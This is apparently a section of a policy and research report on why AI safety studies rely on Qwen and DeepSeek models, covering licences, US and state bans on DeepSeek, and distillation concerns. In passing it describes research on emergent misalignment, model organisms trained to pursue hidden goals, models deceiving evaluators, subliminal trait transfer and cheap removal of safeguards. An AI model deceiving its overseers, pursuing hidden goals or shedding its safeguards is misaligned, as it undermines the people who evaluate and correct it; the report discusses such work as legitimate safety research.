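Other papers use Qwen as one model among several. *Bioalignment* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model first and then a small Qwen model, to check that the result held for a different architecture. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) and *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) compare Qwen models of several sizes with models from other families. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses no Chinese models.

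| Paper | Chinese-developed models | Other main models |
|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | GPT-4o |
| Giordani | Qwen coding model, three versions | None |
| Turner, Soligo and colleagues | Qwen | Llama, Gemma |
| Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues | None | Llama 3.3 70B |
| *AuditBench* | Qwen 3 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen2.5-72B, GLM-4-32B | Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B, Olmo 3 7B |
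| *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* | Qwen2.5-32B, Seed-OSS-36B | GPT-4.1 |
| *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* | Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-72B as grader | None |
| *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
| *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* | Qwen3.5 in three sizes, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B |
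| *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* | 14 Qwen3 models | 5 Llama models, 4 gpt-oss models |
| *Bioalignment* | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama |
| *Behavioural feasible set* | None | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 |

Four of the papers, all on emergent misalignment, use no open-weight model from outside China as a main model. The main open-weight proxy in the auditing papers is Llama 3.3 70B. No paper in the sample uses a DeepSeek model as a main subject, which fits Dunivin's finding that few scientists rely on DeepSeek alone.

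### Did the Llama and Gemma licences push people towards Qwen?

Nathan Lambert, whose team develops the OLMo models, wrote in the May 2025 Interconnects post *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* that many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models come from China. The best remaining models were then Llama and Gemma, whose licences Lambert called "very restrictive" compared with the Chinese ones, in a passage that Willison quotes. An IT department might refuse to approve Llama or Gemma for that reason. Lambert saw an opportunity for Western developers with more liberal licences, including OLMo, and admitted to being biased.

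This explains why a cautious company might reject both the Chinese models and the restricted American ones, but it does not show that people chose Qwen over Llama because of Llama's licence. Fedasiuk comes closer to that claim, attributing the growth of Qwen and DeepSeek to a combination of competitive performance, lower cost and more permissive licences.

Llama's history is a reason not to give the licence much weight. Meta's share of new derivatives peaked in August 2024, when every Llama model had custom terms. Lambert and Brand attribute Llama 3's success partly to its "permissive license", although that licence barred people from using the model's outputs to improve other models. Evidently most developers did not mind Meta's terms while Meta had the models they wanted.

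A permissive licence alone does not explain Qwen's lead, because Western models with such licences have gained far fewer downloads. Lambert's post lists the Allen Institute's OLMo, Microsoft's Phi, Mistral and IBM's models as permissively licensed alternatives. Between August 2025 and March 2026, the Allen Institute's models gained 14.8 million downloads and IBM's gained 8.6 million, while Qwen gained more than 600 million over roughly the same months.

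Lambert and Brand trace Qwen's rise to Qwen2.5, which came out in September 2024. In the same month, Meta added a ban on removing safety measures to its Llama policy. Ordinary developers had little reason to care about the ban, so it can't explain much of the general shift to Qwen. Researchers planning to remove a model's refusals had a strong reason to care, but because the two events coincided, their choice of Qwen doesn't show whether they were avoiding Meta's policy or wanted the newer model.

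Performance probably mattered more to most users. The best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in late 2024 on the rankings that Lambert and Brand follow. In December 2025, 22 models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the leading American open model, on a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Lambert and Brand point out that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use, since people choosing among free models tend to take the best one. For safety researchers, a stronger open model is also a closer proxy for the proprietary systems they worry about.

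A permissive licence makes it easier to publish an altered model and to build on someone else's. That helps explain why so many derivatives are based on Qwen, but researchers also need a good model to start from. Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer now allow a better test of the licence explanation, since they have the same licence as most Qwen models. If researchers keep choosing Qwen over them, the licence was not the main reason.

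### Model sizes and raw versions

Alibaba releases each generation of Qwen in many sizes. Qwen3 models range from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, and Lambert and Brand count 66 of them. A researcher who wants to know whether larger models deceive more needs models that differ in size and in little else. Comparing an 8-billion-parameter Llama with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen would mix the effect of size with those of different data and training. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* uses three sizes of Qwen3.5 for such comparisons, and adds Gemma and Llama models to cover other families.

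Small models also suit researchers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues' agents had one graphics processor and about 30 minutes of training for each attempt, and made roughly 150 scored attempts per problem. Meta used to serve such researchers well, with Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models at 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Then it released Llama 4 in only two versions, both far larger than the 8-billion-parameter model many researchers had used.

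Researchers also want raw models, because if a raw model already shows a behaviour, assistant training did not create it. Giordani's argument about emergent misalignment depended on having the raw Qwen coding model. *Behavioural feasible set* makes the same kind of comparison between the raw and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so Qwen was not the only option.

Alibaba published raw versions of the smaller Qwen3 models, up to 14 billion parameters, but not of the 32-billion-parameter model or the largest one. Lambert at first reported otherwise, then corrected the mistake, noting its "important ramifications for research". *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* also lists a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a raw version. That model's name lacks the word "Base", which the names of the smaller raw models include, so the researchers were probably comparing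 two assistant versions.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are American, permissively licensed and very popular for their size, but the same paper lists no raw version of either one, and they come in only two sizes. They appeared in just 0.7% of single-family papers in early 2026, partly because OpenAI released them in August 2025 and papers take months to write and publish. Dunivin expects their share to rise, but the lack of small and raw versions may keep it below Qwen's.

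### Visible reasoning

DeepSeek's R1 and the newer Qwen models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone who runs the weights can read all of it. Companies that sell access to proprietary models often show customers only a summary. Open reasoning models therefore seem well suited to studying whether a model's written reasoning reflects what it actually does.

There is little sign that this explains the choice of models in the sample, though. Most of the work on emergent misalignment uses Qwen2.5, which predates the feature, and *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* fine-tunes Qwen3.5 with it turned off. It may matter more in studies of reasoning.

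Size is the main obstacle to using DeepSeek itself. R1 has 671 billion parameters, more than most university groups can run, let alone retrain. DeepSeek accounts for 47% of downloads of models above 250 billion parameters, while Qwen accounts for 44% of downloads of models below 10 billion. A group that wants R1's style of reasoning on modest hardware can use DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. By May 2026 the distilled model had 24.7 million downloads, almost exactly as many as R1.

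### Meta's 16-month gap

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and no other open-weight language model until Muse Glimmer in August 2026. In that time Alibaba released Qwen3 and an update to it, then Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives Llama 4 Maverick a score of 14 on the company's index of model ability, compared with 35 for Muse Glimmer and 38 for the slightly smaller Qwen3.6 27B. In Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Lambert argues that 2025 brought "the end of Llama" and that Qwen became the default.

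The gap increased Qwen's lead but did not create it. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, derivatives of Alibaba and DeepSeek models began to outpace those of the major American and European models in January 2025, three months before Llama 4 was released. Similarly, in Dunivin's data, Llama's share of papers that use several model families peaked in 2024.

An early choice of model may have longer-lasting effects in safety research than elsewhere. A company can replace its model when a better one comes out, but a researcher who switches loses the direct comparison with earlier results and must rebuild any model organisms from scratch. Groups studying emergent misalignment in 2026 still chose Qwen2.5 for these reasons, though it was almost two years old. Researchers also continue to use Llama 3.3 for auditing experiments for the same reasons.

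### Chinese licences with restrictions

Not every Qwen or DeepSeek model has a permissive licence. Alibaba released the 3-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 under separate licences, not Apache 2.0. Meinhardt and colleagues describe both models as limited to research applications, though that may be too strict for the 72-billion-parameter model. Three papers in the sample use one of these models. *Bioalignment* uses the smaller, while Chen and colleagues and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* use the larger. A published safety experiment is research on any sensible reading, but a company would have to check the terms before turning the resulting model into a product.

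DeepSeek's December 2024 licence for V3 restricted how people could use the model and, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. For a group planning to publish a model organism, the licence was closer to the older Gemma terms than to a permissive licence. DeepSeek then released R1 under MIT in January 2025, and Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 that April. Chinese models' reputation for having no licence conditions therefore dates largely from 2025. Anyone repeating an older experiment should check the licence of the exact version and size.

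A model released under DeepSeek's name can also carry an American licence. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, so Meta's terms still apply, including the use policy that a researcher might have picked the model to avoid.

Some of the newest Chinese releases have moved back towards restrictions. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn in a joint November 2026 report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The committees present this as the stage at which Chinese developers start to make money from models they first gave away. Meta's Muse Spark Open also has limited commercial terms.

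These terms should not affect a university or a small non-profit, but they could affect safety teams at Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which are large commercial users. Whether an internal experiment counts as commercial use depends on each licence's wording, and these companies may prefer to use an older Qwen model under Apache 2.0 rather than negotiate with a Chinese competitor.

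## What do government restrictions on Chinese-developed models mean for researchers?

Even if Alibaba or DeepSeek releases a model under a permissive licence, a government can still ban it from its own computers. The American rules in force apply to government bodies and, for work under certain contracts, the companies they hire. A private laboratory can still download a Chinese model and publish research on it. The bans also name DeepSeek but not Alibaba's Qwen, which safety researchers use far more. They therefore disrupt little published safety research today, although one defence law lets the Pentagon extend its ban to Qwen without further approval from Congress.

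### The DeepSeek order

On October 20, 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. DHS issued it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which set up a council to examine suppliers that might threaten national security. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the council takes referrals from inside or outside the government and recommends action. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defence agencies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The first order under the law excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from intelligence agencies' purchases, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement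 Begins*.

Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the main terms of the DeepSeek order. Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and must keep their products off approved lists and online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove these products from their systems, along with third-party products built on DeepSeek's technology. Both duties took effect when DHS issued the order. The duty to remove a product applies however the agency got it, so it covers free downloads as well as purchases.

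An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must request an exception in writing and give a "compelling justification". Examples of acceptable reasons include the effect on the agency's mission-critical functions and the national interest. Research is not among the examples. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, approves or refuses each request.

Agencies have 60 days to apply from the date the order was issued. The order is dated July 24, so the period apparently ended on September 22, four weeks before the terms were published. If DHS counts from publication instead, agencies have until December 19. Bot Mutiny notes that the notice does not specify which date applies. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, gives June 26 as the order's date and reports that agencies must apply 60 days in advance, but the passages Bot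 Mutiny quotes support neither detail.

### Apps, servers and downloaded weights

DeepSeek's app sends what a user types to the company's servers. People can also use a DeepSeek model on another company's servers or download the weights and run them on a machine with no internet connection.

Most of the reasons Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave for the order concern DeepSeek's app and hosted service, and do not apply to model weights on an isolated machine. Mullin wrote that the service collects personal information and may track users, and that government staff could send sensitive data to China through their prompts. Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to private companies' infrastructure. Mullin also relied on research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

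Mullin's remaining concern, that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", does apply. Weights are only numbers, but some file formats for storing them can also carry executable code, and a model's repository may include scripts. A laboratory can reduce this risk by choosing a format that stores only numbers and by reading any script before running it. Harmful behaviour learned in training is harder to rule out.

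It is safer for agency staff to assume that downloaded weights count as a DeepSeek product, even on a machine that never connects to the internet, because Mullin listed the models themselves among the dangers. *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an article from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that the DHS order never uses the word "weights", but this is a weak reason to think DHS meant only software and services.

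### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

The order also covers third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations". DHS did not define the phrase, and reporters paraphrase it differently. Bot Mutiny refers to products built on DeepSeek implementations, while *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026) refers to services developed using the app.

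On a narrow reading, the phrase covers products, such as programming assistants, that run DeepSeek's weights or send requests to its service.

Read broadly, the phrase could cover anything whose developers used DeepSeek, including an American model trained partly on R1's answers or a program that a DeepSeek model helped to write. It might even cover models trained with GRPO, a training method that DeepSeek published in 2024 and many other developers have adopted. DHS is very unlikely to have wanted agencies to remove all of these, but the wording sets no clear limit.

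Agencies would also struggle to apply the wide reading. Very few models on Hugging Face declare their training data, so an agency often cannot tell whether a model was trained on DeepSeek's outputs. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party implementations as a major tracking challenge.

### Five rules compared

The order does not apply to national security systems or the most restricted intelligence systems. Congress dealt with defence and intelligence agencies separately in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, and some states have their own rules.

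| Rule | Whom it binds | What it covers | Does it cover weights run locally? | Does it cover Qwen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS Order 2026-01 | Federal civilian agencies | DeepSeek products and third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" | Probably | No |
| Defence act, section 1532 | The Defense Department, and contractors when they work on its contracts | AI developed by DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer or related companies | Yes | Only if the Secretary of Defense issues guidance |
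| Defence act, section 6604 | Intelligence agencies' national security systems | DeepSeek and successor applications | Unclear | No |
| Commerce Department notice, 2025 | Staff using government devices | Apps and websites related to DeepSeek | Unclear | No |
| Virginia Executive Order 46, 2025 | State executive agencies, their contractors and users of state wireless networks | Downloading or using DeepSeek's AI | Probably | No |

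### Federal evaluators

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests AI models for the government. It is part of the Commerce Department, which is civilian, so the DeepSeek order applies to it.

Before the order, in early 2025, Commerce Department bureaus told staff not to use DeepSeek on government devices, according to Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*. One email listed "applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek". The list did not include weights, although the page where DeepSeek publishes them is probably a related website.

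NIST still tests Chinese models. According to the joint report of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, NIST found that a model from Zhipu was the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. The order does not name Zhipu, so NIST can repeat this kind of test without an exception. To test a DeepSeek model, it would have to persuade CISA to grant one. It has a good case, because measuring a model's risks is part of its job and requires running the model.

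Timing may be a bigger problem than the merits of the request. If agencies had only the 60 days after July 24 to apply, a NIST scientist who wants to test a DeepSeek model released in 2027 would have missed the deadline. DHS may not have meant this, but a careful agency would ask CISA before downloading anything.

Evaluators at intelligence agencies have an express research exception that civilian evaluators lack, even though civilian evaluators' work is usually less sensitive. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* describes a ban defined in terms of a "covered application", which fits an app better than a file of weights. Carahsoft's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY26* adds that the section allows limited exceptions for national security and research if the agency takes steps to reduce the risk.

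None of these rules stops a federal evaluator from repeating an experiment on Qwen. The evaluator could load the Qwen models from AuditBench on an agency computer, but would need an exception to load a similar set built on DeepSeek.

### Contractors

Exclusion orders also affect companies through a standard clause in federal contracts, FAR 52.204-30. According to PilieroMazza, a contractor may not provide a product that an applicable order excludes, or use it in performing the contract. The contractor must also keep checking SAM.gov, the government's website for its suppliers, for new orders.

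The clause does not define "use". After the Acronis order, the National Law Review warned that contractors could only guess which uses are prohibited. Running a DeepSeek model to produce results for an agency is clearly use. If an engineer asks a DeepSeek model to explain an error message and then fixes the agency's software, it is less clear whether the company has used DeepSeek in performing the contract.

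This clause governs contracts, but many academics receive federal money as grants. A grant from a civilian agency therefore does not by itself bind a university to the clause, although the agency may attach similar conditions.

Defence contractors face a stricter and clearer rule. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, reproduced by AGORA, required the Defense Department to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems within 30 days of enactment. The ban also covers AI from High Flyer, any company that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, and any company in which it holds at least a 20% stake. Contractors may not use such AI "with respect to the performance of a contract with the Department".

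For contractors, the ban applies only to work done under the contract, so a company with a Pentagon contract may still study DeepSeek in a separate project that it funds itself. Within the contract, even a minor use is forbidden. Suppose the Pentagon hires a laboratory to test an American model for deception, and the laboratory uses a DeepSeek model to grade the answers. The laboratory breaches the ban, even though the model under test is American and the Pentagon never receives a copy of the grader.

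Companies may avoid DeepSeek more widely than the law requires. In *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), Freshfields expects that contractors and their subcontractors will have to certify compliance. A false certification could expose them to claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that obtain government money through false statements. Freshfields also warns that the ban on "successor" AI could be read broadly. A company that shares computers and code between projects may find it simpler to forbid DeepSeek altogether.

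Section 1532 allows the Secretary of Defense to waive the ban case by case for "scientifically valid research", a term taken from a 2002 law on education research, or for evaluation or testing needed for national security. A deception study on DeepSeek could qualify on either ground, but the Secretary decides and must also take steps to reduce any risk.

### Qwen and the Pentagon

For other Chinese developers, Section 1532 requires the Secretary only to consider excluding their AI. This provision applies to any "covered artificial intelligence company", a category that includes every AI developer domiciled in China. The ban covers these companies' models only if the Secretary decides that their AI poses a risk to national security and issues guidance, so the text does not support Freshfields' description of them as already banned. A contractor who uses Qwen should therefore check for such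 guidance before starting any Pentagon work.

The Pentagon lists Alibaba as a Chinese military company. In June 2026, *Class Deviation* (2026), a memo from the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War, put into effect a ban on Pentagon contracts with any listed company for goods, services or technology. Alibaba went to court, and in July the office revised the memo to carry out a temporary court order suspending a related rule against hiring companies that use Alibaba's lobbyists. Under the revised memo, contracting officers had to keep treating Alibaba as a Chinese military company for all other purposes.

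The listing restricts the Pentagon's contracts with Alibaba. It does not forbid anyone to use Qwen, and downloading the free weights from Hugging Face involves no Pentagon contract. But a university's compliance office may see "Chinese military company" next to Alibaba's name and refuse to approve Qwen, particularly if the university does defence work. The researcher would then have to explain what the listing covers.

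### Public universities under a state ban

Texas, New York and Virginia all restricted DeepSeek in early 2025. Virginia's order, as described in Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), bars state agency employees from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI on state-issued devices. It also bars contractors from doing so on equipment that the state owns or leases, and anyone from doing so through a wireless network that the state owns, operates or maintains.

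Virginia's Executive Order 46 applies to executive offices and executive branch agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*. Whether a public university counts as an agency depends on state law, so the university's lawyers should answer that question before a laboratory relies on either view. The lawyers should also confirm that the order still stands, because Virginia has changed governors since it was signed.

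If the order does bind the university, a professor with a state-issued computer cannot avoid the ban by running the weights locally, because the order forbids both downloading and using the model. A graphics processor in the university's computing centre is also state equipment. A student who downloads the weights at home and runs them on a personal laptop is in a better position, because the employee rule covers state-issued devices and a model already on the laptop needs no network. If the student downloads the weights over the campus wireless network, the third part of the order may apply.

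Virginia's reasons only partly support such a broad ban. The order relied on studies that found the DeepSeek app transmitted unencrypted data, which is not a problem when a laboratory runs the weights itself. The studies also found that the model failed to block harmful prompts and that people could easily trick it into ignoring its safeguards. These are faults of the model itself that safety researchers would want to study, and banning it from university computers makes that harder.

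In February 2025, legislators in Georgia and Kansas were considering bills that would ban DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models from state devices. A ban that broad would affect far more safety research than a ban on DeepSeek alone, because it would include Qwen.

A university can reduce the uncertainty with its own written policy. The policy should distinguish DeepSeek's app from downloaded weights, because a rule that mentions only "DeepSeek" leaves each laboratory to guess what it covers. It should also name the person who can approve an experiment and state which computers researchers may use. The policy would not override a state ban, but it would stop staff from treating a ban on the app as a ban on every Chinese model.

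### Private laboratories and researchers abroad

A non-profit such as Truthful AI could repeat the emergent misalignment study on a DeepSeek model and publish the altered weights without breaking any of the American rules described here. A company's safety team could do the same, as long as the experiment is not part of its work under a government contract.

The choice of base model may still affect who can use the results. If a non-profit publishes a model organism built on DeepSeek, a civilian agency needs an exception to load it, and a defence contractor needs a waiver to use it in Pentagon work. A laboratory that wants government evaluators to test its methods therefore has a reason to release a version built on another model.

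Allied governments have mostly restricted what their own staff may use. Australia and South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government systems in February 2025. University researchers in those countries, much like those in the United States, need to know whether the restrictions cover their university's computers.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek from processing Italian users' personal data. The block affected private users too, but it applied to DeepSeek's service and not to downloaded weights.

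### DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the version of Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, has both an American and a Chinese developer. Meta did the original, much larger training run, and DeepSeek then changed how the model reasons.

The model's connection to China creates no legal duty for a private American laboratory, but Meta's terms still apply. The laboratory could ask Meta to permit a use those terms forbid, but DeepSeek cannot grant that permission.

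DeepSeek developed, named and published the model, so it is a DeepSeek product under the DHS order even though it started as Llama. A federal evaluator therefore needs an exception from CISA to have it on an agency computer, and must then also follow Meta's use policy.

Section 1532 leads to the same result for a defence contractor. The ban applies to "any" AI that DeepSeek developed and does not require DeepSeek to have done all the work, so Meta's part in developing the model does not exempt it. A public university in Virginia would also have trouble arguing that a model with DeepSeek's name is not "DeepSeek's AI".

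Suppose an American university trains this model to pursue a hidden goal and publishes the result. Following Meta's naming rule, the university might call its version Llama-Hidden-Goal-70B. A federal employee would have no reason to connect that name with DeepSeek, yet the file would contain weights that DeepSeek trained. Even on the narrow reading, the university's version is a third-party product developed using a DeepSeek implementation. The university should therefore list every model it was built from on the download page.

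The result may change if the university starts from Meta's original Llama and trains it on a public dataset of R1's answers. The new model contains no DeepSeek weights, and Section 1532 probably does not cover it, because the university developed it. The DHS order covers it only if producing the dataset with R1 counts as "using DeepSeek implementations". A defence contractor could therefore use the university's model but not DeepSeek's, even though the two could behave almost identically, since both start from the same Llama model and are trained on R1's answers.

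### Proposals that are not yet in force

The two House committees' joint report, published on November 20, 2026, has no legal force. Its five groups of recommendations call for an American alternative to Chinese models, better knowledge of which models are in use, stronger defences and sharing of threat information, penalties for illicit extraction from American models, and durable rules agreed with allies. The American alternative would probably help safety researchers most, but it gets only about a page of the recommendations, against about five for threat information and defences.

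Congress has also considered broader bans. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, the No Adversarial AI Act would require the government to keep a public list of AI developed by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and ban federal use of anything on it. The list could include Qwen. The bill makes exceptions for research, training and national security, so a civilian evaluator might find it easier to work under than the DeepSeek order.

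A narrower Senate bill, S. 765, would ban the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High Flyer, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. DHS has since done much of this by order. Both bills date from 2025 and will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to a listed company but does not forbid people to use what the company publishes. Zhipu is already on the list, and researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere could still use its GLM-4-32B in a safety paper this year. If Commerce added DeepSeek or Alibaba, Americans could still download their models. Anyone planning to send unpublished technology to a listed company, for example in a joint project, would need legal advice first.

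### Should restrictions cover research?

The House committees compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees expect models to be harder to remove. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product, and the product's buyers may never learn where the model came from.

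This is a good argument about commercial products, but it is weaker for published experiments. The committees gathered much of their evidence from companies that build commercial products, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the programming-tool developer Anysphere. A safety paper normally names the exact model and version, and no payment system or power supply depends on the experiment. Researchers who have to abandon a model lose time and the ability to compare results, which matters to them but does not endanger national security.

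The committees also describe attacks on several South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Banning such models from government computers would not have stopped this attacker, but it could slow down the people who need to learn what the model can do and how to defend against it. The committees warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars. A ban could also slow down evaluators, who have to test that model, and preferably altered versions of it, to know how serious the danger is.

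Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, argues that who operates the server matters more than who made the model. This answers Mullin's concerns about data reaching China. Johnson points out that some of the order's privacy concerns could apply to American models. Any hosted chatbot, including one from a company in California, receives what its users type.

Sacks's argument does not address the committees' claim that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. A model keeps whatever it learned in training, no matter who owns the server. That risk is a good reason not to connect an untested model to government records, but not to stop evaluators from looking for such behaviour on an isolated computer.

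DHS could accommodate this research without lifting the ban. It could let CISA grant standing exceptions for isolated testing, with no deadline tied to the date of the order. It could also define "DeepSeek implementations" so that agencies know which derivatives they may load. Congress already allows waivers for research and testing under the Pentagon's stricter ban.

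## Does a model's origin weaken what a safety experiment on it shows?

A researcher who is free to use a Qwen or DeepSeek model still has to persuade readers that the result is evidence about other models. A sceptic can object that the Chinese developer may have trained the model on answers from the American systems it now stands in for, that Chinese content rules may have distorted its behaviour, or that it may have weak safeguards or hidden flaws. There is some evidence for most of these concerns, but they weaken some claims much more than others. They have little effect on a comparison of one model before and after fine-tuning, but a claim about how common a behaviour is, or about how GPT or Claude behaves, needs more support.

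### Training on American models' answers

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The companies allegedly used resellers to get around the American developers' regional restrictions.

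Whether the alleged distillation matters for a safety experiment depends partly on when the model was released. The agencies say Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025. Alibaba had released both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 by April 2025, so that distillation could not have affected how either behaved at release. It could have affected the later Qwen3.5, which Chen and colleagues used. The agencies also accuse the six companies as a group of distillation since at least late 2024, so some doubt remains about Qwen3.

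According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, so DeepSeek could not have used those two to train the original R1, released in January 2025. The agencies may have had later DeepSeek models in mind.

According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told a journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model was trained on web text, including any written by AI. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, could not be certain that R1 had never trained on OpenAI examples, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's method could probably work without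 them.

Outsiders find it hard to settle such disputes by questioning the model. Martin, Stangl and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSh*t* that the security company HiddenLayer found R1 sometimes claimed to come from OpenAI. R1 could have learned this from ChatGPT transcripts on the web, without deliberate distillation. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) tested for such slips systematically. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's closed Qwen-Max were among the models with the most suspicious answers, and Qwen-Max showed more signs of distillation than the open Qwen2.5 models.

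A better test compares a model with an earlier version of itself. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much more probability the newer version assigns to each candidate teacher's text than the older version does. On 19 models they had distilled themselves, this method identified the right teacher out of four almost every time. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the best match was DeepSeek R1, which is also Chinese, so a Chinese model's teacher need not be American. The method assumes a single teacher and distillation in the last stage of training, so its scope is narrow.

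Writing style is weaker evidence of a model's origin. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had leading models guess which laboratory's model had written a story or article. The best guessers were right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but they usually mistook Alibaba's Qwen3.8 for GPT. Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason, though the guessers may just know GPT's style better than Qwen's.

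### A closer copy but a poorer second witness

If a Qwen model did learn from GPT's answers, it probably resembles GPT more closely, which makes it a better open proxy but a poorer independent check. For example, if Alibaba had trained its coding model on GPT's answers, Betley's Qwen result would be weaker evidence that emergent misalignment isn't peculiar to OpenAI's training. The agencies' allegation against Alibaba doesn't go back as far as that model, and Turner, Soligo and colleagues later reproduced the effect in Llama and Gemma models. It therefore seems unlikely that the cause is something only GPT and Qwen share.

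A student model may also resemble its teacher in some ways but not others. *DART* (2026) describes a student that learned to reason like its teacher but did not learn the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe. An experiment on such a student could overstate how easily the teacher would misbehave.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model distilled from another can copy more than the training text shows. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Cloud and colleagues instructed one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as cats. They asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction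 about the animal. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often chose the teacher's.

If Qwen could acquire unwanted traits from Claude or GPT in this way, inspecting the training text would not reveal them. A researcher who saw a Qwen model deceive its evaluators could not tell whether the tendency came from Alibaba's training or from an American model.

But Cloud and colleagues also found that the trait mostly failed to pass unless teacher and student came from the same base model. For example, it did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

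A simplified calculation shows why shared starting weights matter. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and a small change Δ to those weights gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by roughly JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. A training step that narrows this gap moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that movement and Δ is proportional to the squared length of JΔ, which can't be negative. So even if the input is a list of numbers, the step never moves the student's weights against the teacher's change, and it usually moves them partly in the same direction. If the student starts from different weights, the same Δ may not produce the trait in it, and the argument no longer works.

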